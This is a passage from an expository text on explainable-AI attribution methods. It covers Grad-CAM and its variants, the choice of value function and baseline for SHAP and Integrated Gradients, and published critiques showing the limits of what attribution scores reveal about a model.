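A Grad-CAM map can show that the cat in an image matters to the network's prediction without showing which features led it to predict "tiger cat". Guided Grad-CAM adds this detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the output of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the ReLUs. The result highlights the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog beside it. The fine detail is less trustworthy than the location, since guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM later failed randomization tests that Grad-CAM passed.

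Grad-CAM++ addresses a different problem, that of several objects of the same class in one image. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, give an example with three feature maps of 80 positions each, which respond to different instances of an object at 15, 4 and 2 positions. If the slope is 1 wherever a map responds, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest instance nearly disappears from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive slopes and gives each its own coefficient:

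wₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵏᵢⱼ × ReLU(∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ)

In the usual implementation, the coefficient is

cᵏᵢⱼ = 1 / (2 + sᵏ × ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ)

where sᵏ is the sum of all the numbers in map k. If the maps in the example are 1 where they respond and 0 elsewhere, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which are much closer together.

In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) found that in real networks, unlike in this example, the second term in the denominator is usually small compared with 2. For one image in VGG-16, most coefficients lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and the pattern held across 10,000 images. With a constant coefficient of 1/2, the weights in the example would be 7.5, 2 and 1, the same proportions as in Grad-CAM, so the formula does little to solve the problem that motivated it.

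Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the feature maps. They compare this to solving cx = x² for c by differentiating both sides with c held constant, which gives c = 2x instead of c = x.

Grad-CAM++ still did better than Grad-CAM in tests where the network was given only the highlighted parts of an image. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' test on ImageNet, the network's confidence fell by an average of 37% with Grad-CAM++ and 47% with Grad-CAM. Lerma and Lucas attribute the advantage to Grad-CAM++ using only positive slopes. In their similar test on 4,219 images, the network's output was typically 1.27 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.25 times as high with a version of Grad-CAM whose only change was to drop negative slopes. Such tests also favour heatmaps that highlight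 more of the image, because highlighting all of it would leave the confidence unchanged.

Other variants don't use the gradient. Ablation-CAM, for example, sets each feature map to 0 in turn and computes its weight from the drop in the score. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, gradient-free variants often do better on tests of faithfulness or localization but can take more computation, so Grad-CAM-style methods remain the most convenient first check. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that Ablation-CAM and most other variants still use one weight per map, so they can also highlight parts of the image that the network ignores.

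Researchers have also recently tried to sharpen the heatmaps. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) lets the weights vary by position and combines layers of different resolution, which helps with small objects. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) proposes RefineCAM, which also combines maps from several layers.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Each layer then mixes information between tokens through a mechanism called attention.

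A common way to adapt Grad-CAM to vision transformers is to take one number from each patch's token and arrange these numbers in the original grid of patches. This grid then serves as a feature map in the usual formulas. But a token in a late layer also carries information from other patches, so it is less closely tied to its own place in the image.

The choice of layer matters more in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. The classifier in a standard vision transformer uses only one token, which is added to the patch tokens to represent the whole image. The final layer's patch tokens don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and a map based on them can be nearly blank. Maps from intermediate layers often look more plausible.

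In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places within each layer from which a user could take the numbers, and two ways of computing the weights. For a model with 12 layers, that makes 144 possible maps. When they computed maps for one photograph of a dog, some highlighted the dog, others the background, and some looked almost inverted.

They then examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that specified one, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Readers of most of these papers therefore can't tell which map they are looking at, and the researchers could have picked the most convincing one, deliberately or not. The sample covers only selected conferences and one journal, but the problem applies to any paper that reports "Grad-CAM"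 on a transformer without specifying the layer, the numbers used and how the weights were computed.

### How well it locates objects

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the ImageNet localization task, which requires naming the main object in an image and drawing a box around it. They kept the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The network had been trained only on class labels.

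The table gives the results for the network's top answer. It includes c-MWP, an earlier method that traces a class back through the network using probabilities. The third column of figures, calculated from the first two, shows how often the box was wrong when the class was right. The last column compares the heatmaps with occlusion on a different set of 2,510 images. A score of 1 means both methods rank the patches in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

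| Method | Localization error | Classification error | Wrong box, given the right class | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 61.12% | 30.38% | 44% | – |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 30.38% | 58% | 0.220 |
| Class activation mapping | 57.20% | 33.40% | 36% | 0.208 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 30.38% | 38% | 0.254 |

Grad-CAM was clearly better than plain gradients at locating objects. It had a small lead over class activation mapping because it leaves the classifier intact, and the intact classifier is more accurate. When the predicted class was right, the boxes from class activation mapping were slightly better. Class activation mapping also had a lower localization error when five answers were allowed, 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

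The correlation with occlusion is better evidence about the network, because occlusion tests the network directly. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the earlier methods. The ranking supports this, but a correlation of 0.254 is low. Grad-CAM highlights many patches that make little difference when covered, and leaves out many that make a large difference. Some of the disagreement may come from occlusion, which misses duplicated evidence and gives results that depend on the size of the covering square.

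### Finding an object and explaining a decision

A map that outlines the object well may not be a good explanation. Draelos and Carin give the example of a network that recognises trains by the tracks. A faithful map would highlight the tracks and score badly on a test that compares it with the outline of the train. Such tests are valid only if the network uses the object, and the user often wants to find out whether it does.

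On two networks where HiResCAM is provably exact, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of objects than HiResCAM's did, by 31.8% to 29.1% on one network and 29.4% to 28.9% on the other. They suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the highlighted area beyond what the network used, so that it covers more of the object. This is useful for cutting objects out of photographs without hand-drawn outlines, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what the network relied on.

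Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still located the two animals, although the network now gave both classes probabilities close to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness to adversarial noise, but the robustness is in locating objects, since neither map explains why the network predicted "airliner".

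Draelos and Carin argue that only a mathematical proof can show that a method is faithful to a type of model. Domeniconi and colleagues instead build artificial data with known correct attributions, so they can check whether the usual evaluation measures identify faithful maps.

Comparing a heatmap with an object's outline can still help show which regions a model relies on if the heatmap method is known to be faithful to the model. *endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for auditing colonoscopy classifiers, counts the images where the classifier is at least 90% confident of a lesion but the heatmap peaks outside it. A high count would suggest that the classifier relies on the lesion's surroundings if the heatmaps come from HiResCAM on a suitable network, but Grad-CAM heatmaps from a network that doesn't end in average pooling could be misrepresenting what the classifier used.

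### The doctor and nurse classifier

Grad-CAM's best-known practical result was finding a gender bias in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The classifier did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on a separate test set.

The heatmaps often highlighted the person's face and hair, and the classifier labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. In the examples they show, the new heatmaps highlight white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses'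 uniforms.

The heatmaps alone could not have established the gender bias. A bright patch over a face shows where the network found evidence, but not whether it used gender or another property, such as age, expression or a surgical cap. The heatmaps gave a reason to count the men and women in each class, and those counts, together with the pattern of errors, indicated that the network was using gender. Retraining supported this explanation, since the classes were no larger than before and extra data could not account for the result.

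## What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients replace it with another value, and the scores depend on that value. Grad-CAM avoids this choice because it computes gradients only at the original input.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area and number of rooms, and is given a one-room flat of 25 square metres. To measure what the number of rooms contributes, a method could replace it with a fixed number, such as the average. It could draw the number from background data, which would sometimes produce a 25-square-metre flat with six rooms. Or it could draw only from flats of about 25 square metres. Each option defines a different value function v(S), which keeps the features in a coalition S at their values x_S and fills in the rest.

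| Rule | What replaces the absent features | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | Their values in one reference input x′ | f(x_S, x′_rest) |
| Marginal | Draws from background data, whatever x_S is | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] |
| Conditional | Draws from cases that share the values x_S | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] |
| Causal | Values that would follow if someone set the features in S to x_S in the real world | E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] |

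Here X is a random input from the data and E is an average. The "do" comes from causal inference and means that a value is set rather than observed. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational".

Covering part of an image with a grey patch uses a single baseline. LIME's tabular version resembles the marginal rule but draws each column separately. Kernel SHAP takes all the absent values from one background row, which preserves the correlations between them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the choice between whole rows and separate draws changes even the total to be divided among the features. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average of x₁x₂ is 1/2 when whole rows are drawn but 1/4 when each column is drawn separately.

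### A feature and its exact copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the marginal and conditional rules on the same kind of data. The model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, ignores x₂, which is an exact copy of x₁. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the remaining 1/2 is divided between the two features.

Under the marginal rule, revealing x₁ raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1 and revealing x₂ never changes it, so the scores are 1/2 and 0. Under the conditional rule, x₂ being 1 implies that x₁ is also 1, so whichever feature is revealed first raises the expected output to 1 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/4, even though the model never uses x₂.

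The marginal rule avoids this by running the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur. That is harmless for f = x₁, but not for every model. The four models below make identical predictions on the two inputs that can occur.

| Model | Marginal scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
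| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

These models differ only on the impossible inputs, so real data can't distinguish them. The marginal scores depend on those differences, including the last model's wild behaviour, which doesn't affect any real prediction. The conditional scores don't depend on them, so they can't show whether a model uses x₁ or x₂.

### The case for the marginal rule

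Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule, which Lundberg and Lee used only to approximate their conditional definition of SHAP, is the correct definition. They distinguish a real-world property, such as a person's actual income, from the number entered into the model. Actual income affects and is affected by other features, but changing the entered number can change only the model's output, not its other inputs. Intervening on the inputs therefore leads to the marginal rule, which doesn't require knowing how the features influence one another in the world.

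Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models and measured how far each rule's scores were from the "true" contribution, which they defined as a feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. This is the marginal score of a linear model, so the marginal rule was bound to come closest.

Sundararajan and Najmi give practical reasons to distrust conditional scores. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional rule still gave non-zero scores to the other seven. In a fairness audit, such a score could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a protected attribute.

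Conditional scores can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y and the data consist of three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score of y is 16.1 at (1, 0) but −7.9 at (1, 1), although raising y raises the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so knowing that y = 0 raises the expected output. The score is correct as a measure of information, but a reader would probably conclude that high values of y lower the model's output.

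The conditional averages are also hard to estimate, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names as a disadvantage of the rule. The obvious estimate averages the model's output over the training cases that match x_S exactly. When measurements are precise, the only match may be the case itself. Whichever feature comes first then identifies the case and gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would give body mass index and sex identical scores. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

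### Objections to both rules

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that either choice causes problems. They illustrate the problem with the marginal rule using a model that has a constructed feature x₃ = x₁x₂. Drawing x₃ from background data while holding x₁ and x₂ fixed almost always breaks the equation. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them are largely arbitrary, yet those outputs affect the explanation of an ordinary case.

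Under the conditional rule, the scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose the model is f = AB, where A and B are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), A and B each score 3/8. If the analyst adds a feature C that is an exact copy of B, the score of A rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each. B and C together now have 1/3, less than B had alone, although the model is unchanged. Two auditors could therefore report different scores for a protected attribute because only one of them listed a feature that duplicates it. Under the marginal rule, an unused copy would score 0 and would not change the other scores.

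Some of their objections apply to Shapley values in general. If a model multiplies independent features that each average 0, all the features get equal scores whatever their values. At the input (10, 0.1), the product is 1 and each feature scores 1/2, but a small change to the second feature changes the output a hundred times as much as an equal change to the first. In another example, the output is 2 − (x − 1)². If x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so x scores 2. A person who wants a higher output might take the positive score as a reason to raise x, but the output is already at its maximum.

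Both examples show the harm in reading a share as a slope, and no choice of value function would prevent this. Kumar and colleagues also question the comparison with the average prediction. A Shapley explanation of this kind accounts for the difference between the output and that average, but there may be no real case with the average prediction, and people usually want a comparison with a case they have in mind.

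### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right rule depends on the purpose. They recommend the marginal rule for explaining a particular model and the conditional rule for learning about the process that generated the data.

They tested the recommendation on models of loans from an online lender. For each applicant, they reset features to their averages, in order of their scores, and tracked the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster when they used marginal scores. But the models were logistic regressions, where a feature's marginal score equals the change in log odds from resetting it, so the result follows almost directly from the definition.

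The more informative experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it keeps the wrong one, the marginal rule gives the right gene no credit. The conditional rule spreads credit over the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

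An Elastic Net, a type of regression that spreads weight over correlated features, achieved a similar result with the marginal rule, recovering more of the true genes than the Lasso did under the same rule. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours. This suggests that researchers who want to learn about the data should consider changing the model before they change the attribution rule.

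Chen and colleagues also see a use for conditional scores on features that a model leaves out. Their model of mortality, based on 25,535 people, did not use body mass index, but the conditional rule gave it a score because it correlates with features such as waist size. Similarly, a score for an excluded protected attribute could reveal that other features act as proxies for it. They add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also reveal this.

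Researchers have not settled on one definition of an absent feature. Popoola and Sheppard still define SHAP by the conditional rule in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice of definition a source of controversy.

### Causal versions

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) also defines absence by intervention, but on the real-world quantities the features describe instead of on the model's inputs. Setting one feature can then change others that depend on it. A feature's score has a direct part, from its own effect on the model's output, and an indirect part, from its influence on other features. Marginal scores contain only the direct part.

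One of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, where the season influences the temperature. The figures here are invented for illustration. Each degree adds 10 rentals, and the average temperature is 15 degrees over the year, 5 in winter and 16 in autumn. On a 13-degree day, the prediction is 20 rentals below the yearly average in either season.

| Rule | Winter day: season, temperature | Autumn day: season, temperature |
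|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, −20 | 0, −20 |
| Causal, averaged over both orders | −50, +30 | +5, −25 |
| Causal, season always first | −100, +80 | +10, −30 |

The causal scores reflect that 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. The conditional rule would give the same scores as the causal rule averaged over both orders. The two rules would give different scores if the model used only the season, for example to predict hotel bookings. The conditional rule would still give the temperature a nonzero score, while the causal rule would give it 0, because a warmer day does not change the season.

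The method in the last row of the table uses only the order in which the cause comes before its effect, an idea that Frye and colleagues had proposed for conditional scores. It gives root causes full credit for their indirect effects but is sensitive to assumptions about the order. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two unrelated binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input scores 1/4. If the user declares that x₁ comes before x₂, the scores become 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂.

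Computing causal scores requires knowing which features influence which. The method can work with partial knowledge, such as a rough ordering of groups of features, but the data alone usually can't confirm it. The explanation therefore depends on the analyst's causal assumptions as well as on the model.

### TreeSHAP's two settings

TreeSHAP users make this choice through a single setting, often without noticing. The value "tree_path_dependent" selects the original algorithm, which uses the training counts stored in the tree. The value "interventional" selects the version that uses background data and computes marginal scores.

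Lundberg and colleagues meant the path-dependent version to approximate the conditional rule. But Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that in general it estimates neither the conditional nor the marginal rule, however large the dataset. In the copied-feature example, a tree that splits only on x₁ contains no information about x₂, so the path-dependent version gives x₂ a score of 0 instead of the 1/4 that the conditional rule requires.

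The path-dependent scores also depend on how the tree is built. Filom and colleagues construct two trees that compute the same function of two features but split on them in different orders. They choose the data so that a training algorithm would be about equally likely to produce either tree. The scores below, calculated from their figures, apply to a region that holds 27% of the data.

| | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
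|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x₂ first | −0.43 | −0.31 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x₁ first | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.38 | −0.36 |

Which feature ranks as more important depends on the tree's structure. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a feature's path-dependent score is positive for one tree and negative for another that makes identical predictions. This is a strong reason to prefer the interventional setting when the goal is to explain how a model uses its inputs.

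The interventional setting needs a good background sample. The SHAP package's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen cases. Using ten times as many cases reduces the typical error to about a third of its size.

Since version 0.47, the package's default has been "auto", which selects the interventional setting if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent one otherwise. Omitting the background data can therefore change how the scores are defined. Another package for Shapley values, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent setting.

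### Baselines for images and text

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. If the baseline is black, every black pixel therefore gets a score of 0, no matter how much the network relies on it.

A model that detects darkness in a single pixel could output 1 − x, where the brightness x runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. For a black pixel, the output is 1, and the pixel's attribution score is 0 with a black baseline, 0.5 with a mid-grey baseline and 1 with a white baseline. Each score correctly measures the change in output from its baseline, but the black baseline gives no credit to the pixel's darkness, which is the only evidence the model has. Baseline Shapley values have the same problem, because replacing a value with itself changes nothing.

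Other baselines have similar problems. A white image gives white pixels a score of zero. A blurred copy of the photograph gives low scores to areas of uniform colour because blurring barely changes them. Random noise favours no colour, but the scores vary from one draw to the next. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares several baselines on image classifiers and stresses that each carries its own assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing. For text, a common baseline replaces the encoding of every word with zeros, which may not represent any word, or the absence of one, to the network.

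Averaging over many baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them. For Shapley values, the marginal rule already does this, using baselines drawn from the background data. Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, does the same for Integrated Gradients, and its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. In the one-pixel example, baselines spread evenly from black to white would give a score of 0.5. But *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) finds that Expected Gradients often overrates irrelevant background pixels. One likely reason is that a random photograph differs from the input almost everywhere, so few pixels get a score of exactly 0.

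A single baseline is more useful when there is a natural comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a rejected loan with a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for anything the applicant can't change. Age then scores 0 by design, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant can change, such as education. Readers need to know how the baseline was chosen, because they could otherwise take the zero as evidence that the model ignores age.

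### Choosing a rule and reporting it

The right choice depends on the question that the scores are supposed to answer.

| Question | Suitable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does this model respond to? | Marginal | Strongly correlated features lead to unrealistic inputs |
| Which features carry information about the output? | Conditional | Unused features get credit, and the averages are hard to estimate |
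| How do causes in the world lead to this prediction? | Causal | The assumed causal structure may be wrong |
| Why does this case differ from that one? | Single baseline | Features with equal values in both cases score 0 |
| What matters in an image with no natural comparison? | Several baselines, reported separately or averaged | Averaging can highlight irrelevant areas |

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that studies should report these along with the scores. To explain how it defines absence, a report should name the value function and the baseline or background data, including how many cases the data contains and how the analyst selected them. It should list the features included in the attribution, since adding a duplicate can change conditional scores. It should also give the software, its version and the setting, because TreeSHAP, for example,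 supports more than one definition of absence.

The report should also state the scale of the output. By default, TreeSHAP explains the raw output of the trees, which is in log odds for a two-class XGBoost model (a common type of tree ensemble). A score of 0.5 then means that the feature added 0.5 to the log odds, not 50 percentage points to the probability.

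## What an attribution lets one infer about a model

A Shapley value or an Integrated Gradients score measures one feature's share of the gap between a prediction and a reference output. Readers often want to know other things, such as what would happen if the feature changed. They may take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, or a score of zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. Both readings can be wrong even when the model has only one feature and the scores are computed exactly.

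### Scores and slopes

A feature's score can be negative even when slightly raising the feature would raise the output. At x = 1, the function f(x) = x² − x has an output of 0 and a slope of 2x − 1 = 1, so a small increase in x raises the output. Suppose the background data are split equally between √0.6 and −√0.6. Then x² averages 0.6 and x averages 0, so the average output is 0.6. As the only feature, x gets the whole difference between the output and this average, a score of −0.6. Someone who read the negative score as the direction of the effect might lower x slightly to raise the output, but the output would fall. The example follows *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which studies such mismatches.

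Other references give the same feature a zero or positive score. With a single feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients produce the same scores.

| Reference value of x | Reference output | Score of x at 1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √0.6 or −√0.6, equally often | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Even for a linear model, a positive score does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Let f(x) = 10 − 2x, with an average x of 5. At x = 3 the output is 4 and the average output is 0, so x scores 4, although raising x lowers the output. The score is positive because x is below its average and has a negative weight. For a linear model, a reader can work out the sign of the weight by checking whether the value is above or below its average. This check can fail for a nonlinear model such as f(x) = x² − x. If the average x is 0 and x = 1 scores −0.6,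 the check suggests a negative slope, but the slope at x = 1 is positive.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the scores solves this problem in general. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test, in which the user answers a yes-or-no question about the model near the input from the scores alone. The question might be whether raising a feature within some small range raises the output. The test's sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability of answering no when the true answer is no, each taken for the model where that probability is lowest. Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution method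 can get a higher total.

Completeness requires the scores to sum to the model's output minus its average output over the background data. Linearity here requires that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), each feature gets the score its own function would get alone, gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal rule meet both conditions.

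The theorem also assumes that some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine a given behaviour inside the neighbourhood with many different behaviours outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, since a network of ReLUs can represent any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces.

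The proof changes the model outside the neighbourhood, which changes the scores but not the correct answer to the question. For example, suppose the input is x = 1, the neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1, and the background values are 1 and −1, equally often. Inside the neighbourhood, model A is x − 1, which rises with x, and model B is 1 − x, which falls. Both output 0 at x = 1. Below 0.9, each model follows a straight line to an output of −6 at x = −1. The average output over the background data is then −3 for both models, so x gets a score of 0 − (−3) = 3 in both.

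A test that receives only this score must treat A and B alike. If it returns "rising" with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. Changing the output at x = −1 to 6 would make both scores −3, and changing it to 0 would make both scores 0, so no score distinguishes the two models. A third model that is flat between 0.9 and 1.1 can also have any of these scores, so we can't use them to tell whether the feature matters near the input either. With more features, bending each one-feature function in a similar way can produce any list of scores.

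The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all models in the class. It doesn't show how common the bad cases are, so it doesn't establish that SHAP is no better than guessing. It covers SHAP only with the marginal rule, and it doesn't cover plain gradients, LIME's usual scores or Grad-CAM because they are not complete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about retraining models with collinear features.

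### Experiments and direct tests

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs in neural networks that were not designed to produce it, using networks they trained on tabular data and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Plain gradients and LIME did better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

These results suggest that the theorem matters for more than contrived functions, but they only cover questions about a model's local behaviour. Gradients measure local change directly, so it is unsurprising that they did better on some tables. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail such a test and still correctly divide the difference between the model's output and the reference output among the features.

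Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would improve an applicant's credit score can enter higher incomes and compare the outputs. To check whether the answer also holds when the applicant's other details vary slightly, the bank can repeat the comparison with small random changes to those details. If a higher income lowers the score for 1% of all such variations, 300 random comparisons have a 95% chance of including at least one.

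Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for direct tests. The number of model runs needed depends on how much error the user will accept. Kernel SHAP also needs many runs and provides no such guarantee. But a direct test checks only what the user thought to test. An auditor with 300 columns and no particular suspicion can't test every combination, and may use attributions to decide which columns to test first.

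### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva introduced another criticism, which compares Shapley values with the logical conditions for a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at the input's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would break the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

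*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives the example of a classifier with four binary features that outputs 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. It could represent an alarm with a mute switch and three sensors, which sounds only if it is unmuted and exactly one sensor has tripped. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the alarm is unmuted but silent because no sensor has tripped. With the sensors in this state, it would be silent even if it were muted. The three sensors form the only minimal sufficient set, so the mute switch x₁ is irrelevant.

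The mute switch nevertheless gets the largest Shapley value. The calculation treats all 16 possible inputs as equally likely, and the table shows how the average output changes when x₁ = 0 is known.

| Sensors already known | Average output before | Average output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

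Each row has the same weight because x₁ is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so the Shapley value of x₁ is the average of the changes, 0.172. Each sensor scores −0.120. The four scores correctly add up to −3/16, which is the output of 0 minus the average output.

The sign of the score offers a partial defence. An unmuted alarm is more likely to sound, so x₁ counts against the silence and ranks first only by absolute size. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the switch can't change the prediction either, since muting a silent alarm leaves it silent. The features in their example are independent, so the marginal and conditional rules give the same scores and the result doesn't depend on correlation.

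A relevant feature can also score zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, describe a family of models with two binary features. One member outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs −0.5 for x₂ = 0 and 1.5 for x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ guarantees the output of 1 whatever the value of x₂, yet the SHAP score of x₁ is zero.

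Adding x₁ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after x₂ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ gets the full 0.25 difference between the output and its average. Yet x₁ alone determines the prediction, so a user would be wrong to read its zero score as "doesn't matter".

### How common and how serious such cases are

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features on each of the 16 possible inputs, for a total of 1,048,544 cases. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

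| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The percentages for functions overstate how often a user with one prediction to explain would encounter the problem. The most striking failure, in the alarm example, occurs in about one case in 600. The third row shows that the defence based on signs covers most reversals but not all. These figures can't be applied to trained models, because training doesn't pick functions at random.

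Later papers showed that the same failures occur beyond tiny binary functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with these failures exist for any number of features above a small minimum. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the argument to classifiers with several classes and to publicly available decision trees. Létoffé and colleagues answer the objection that the examples depend on abrupt jumps by constructing smooth regression models with the same problem, including models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. The proofs establish that bad cases exist, but a developer would still need to know how often training produces them.

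Another objection is that logical relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this objection and prove that an irrelevant feature never appears in a minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction. This is a good reason to care about relevance when the aim is to change a decision. For example, advice about an irrelevant feature doesn't help a rejected applicant, even if the feature has a large Shapley value.

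Relevance also has limitations. A feature is either relevant or not, so one that matters only in a rare combination of values is as relevant as one that decides most cases. The guarantee has to hold for every possible combination, including those that never occur in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves call irrelevance "a fairly demanding condition". If the output is a number rather than a class, someone must decide how large a difference counts as a change. That threshold affects which features are relevant, much as the choice of background data affects Shapley values.

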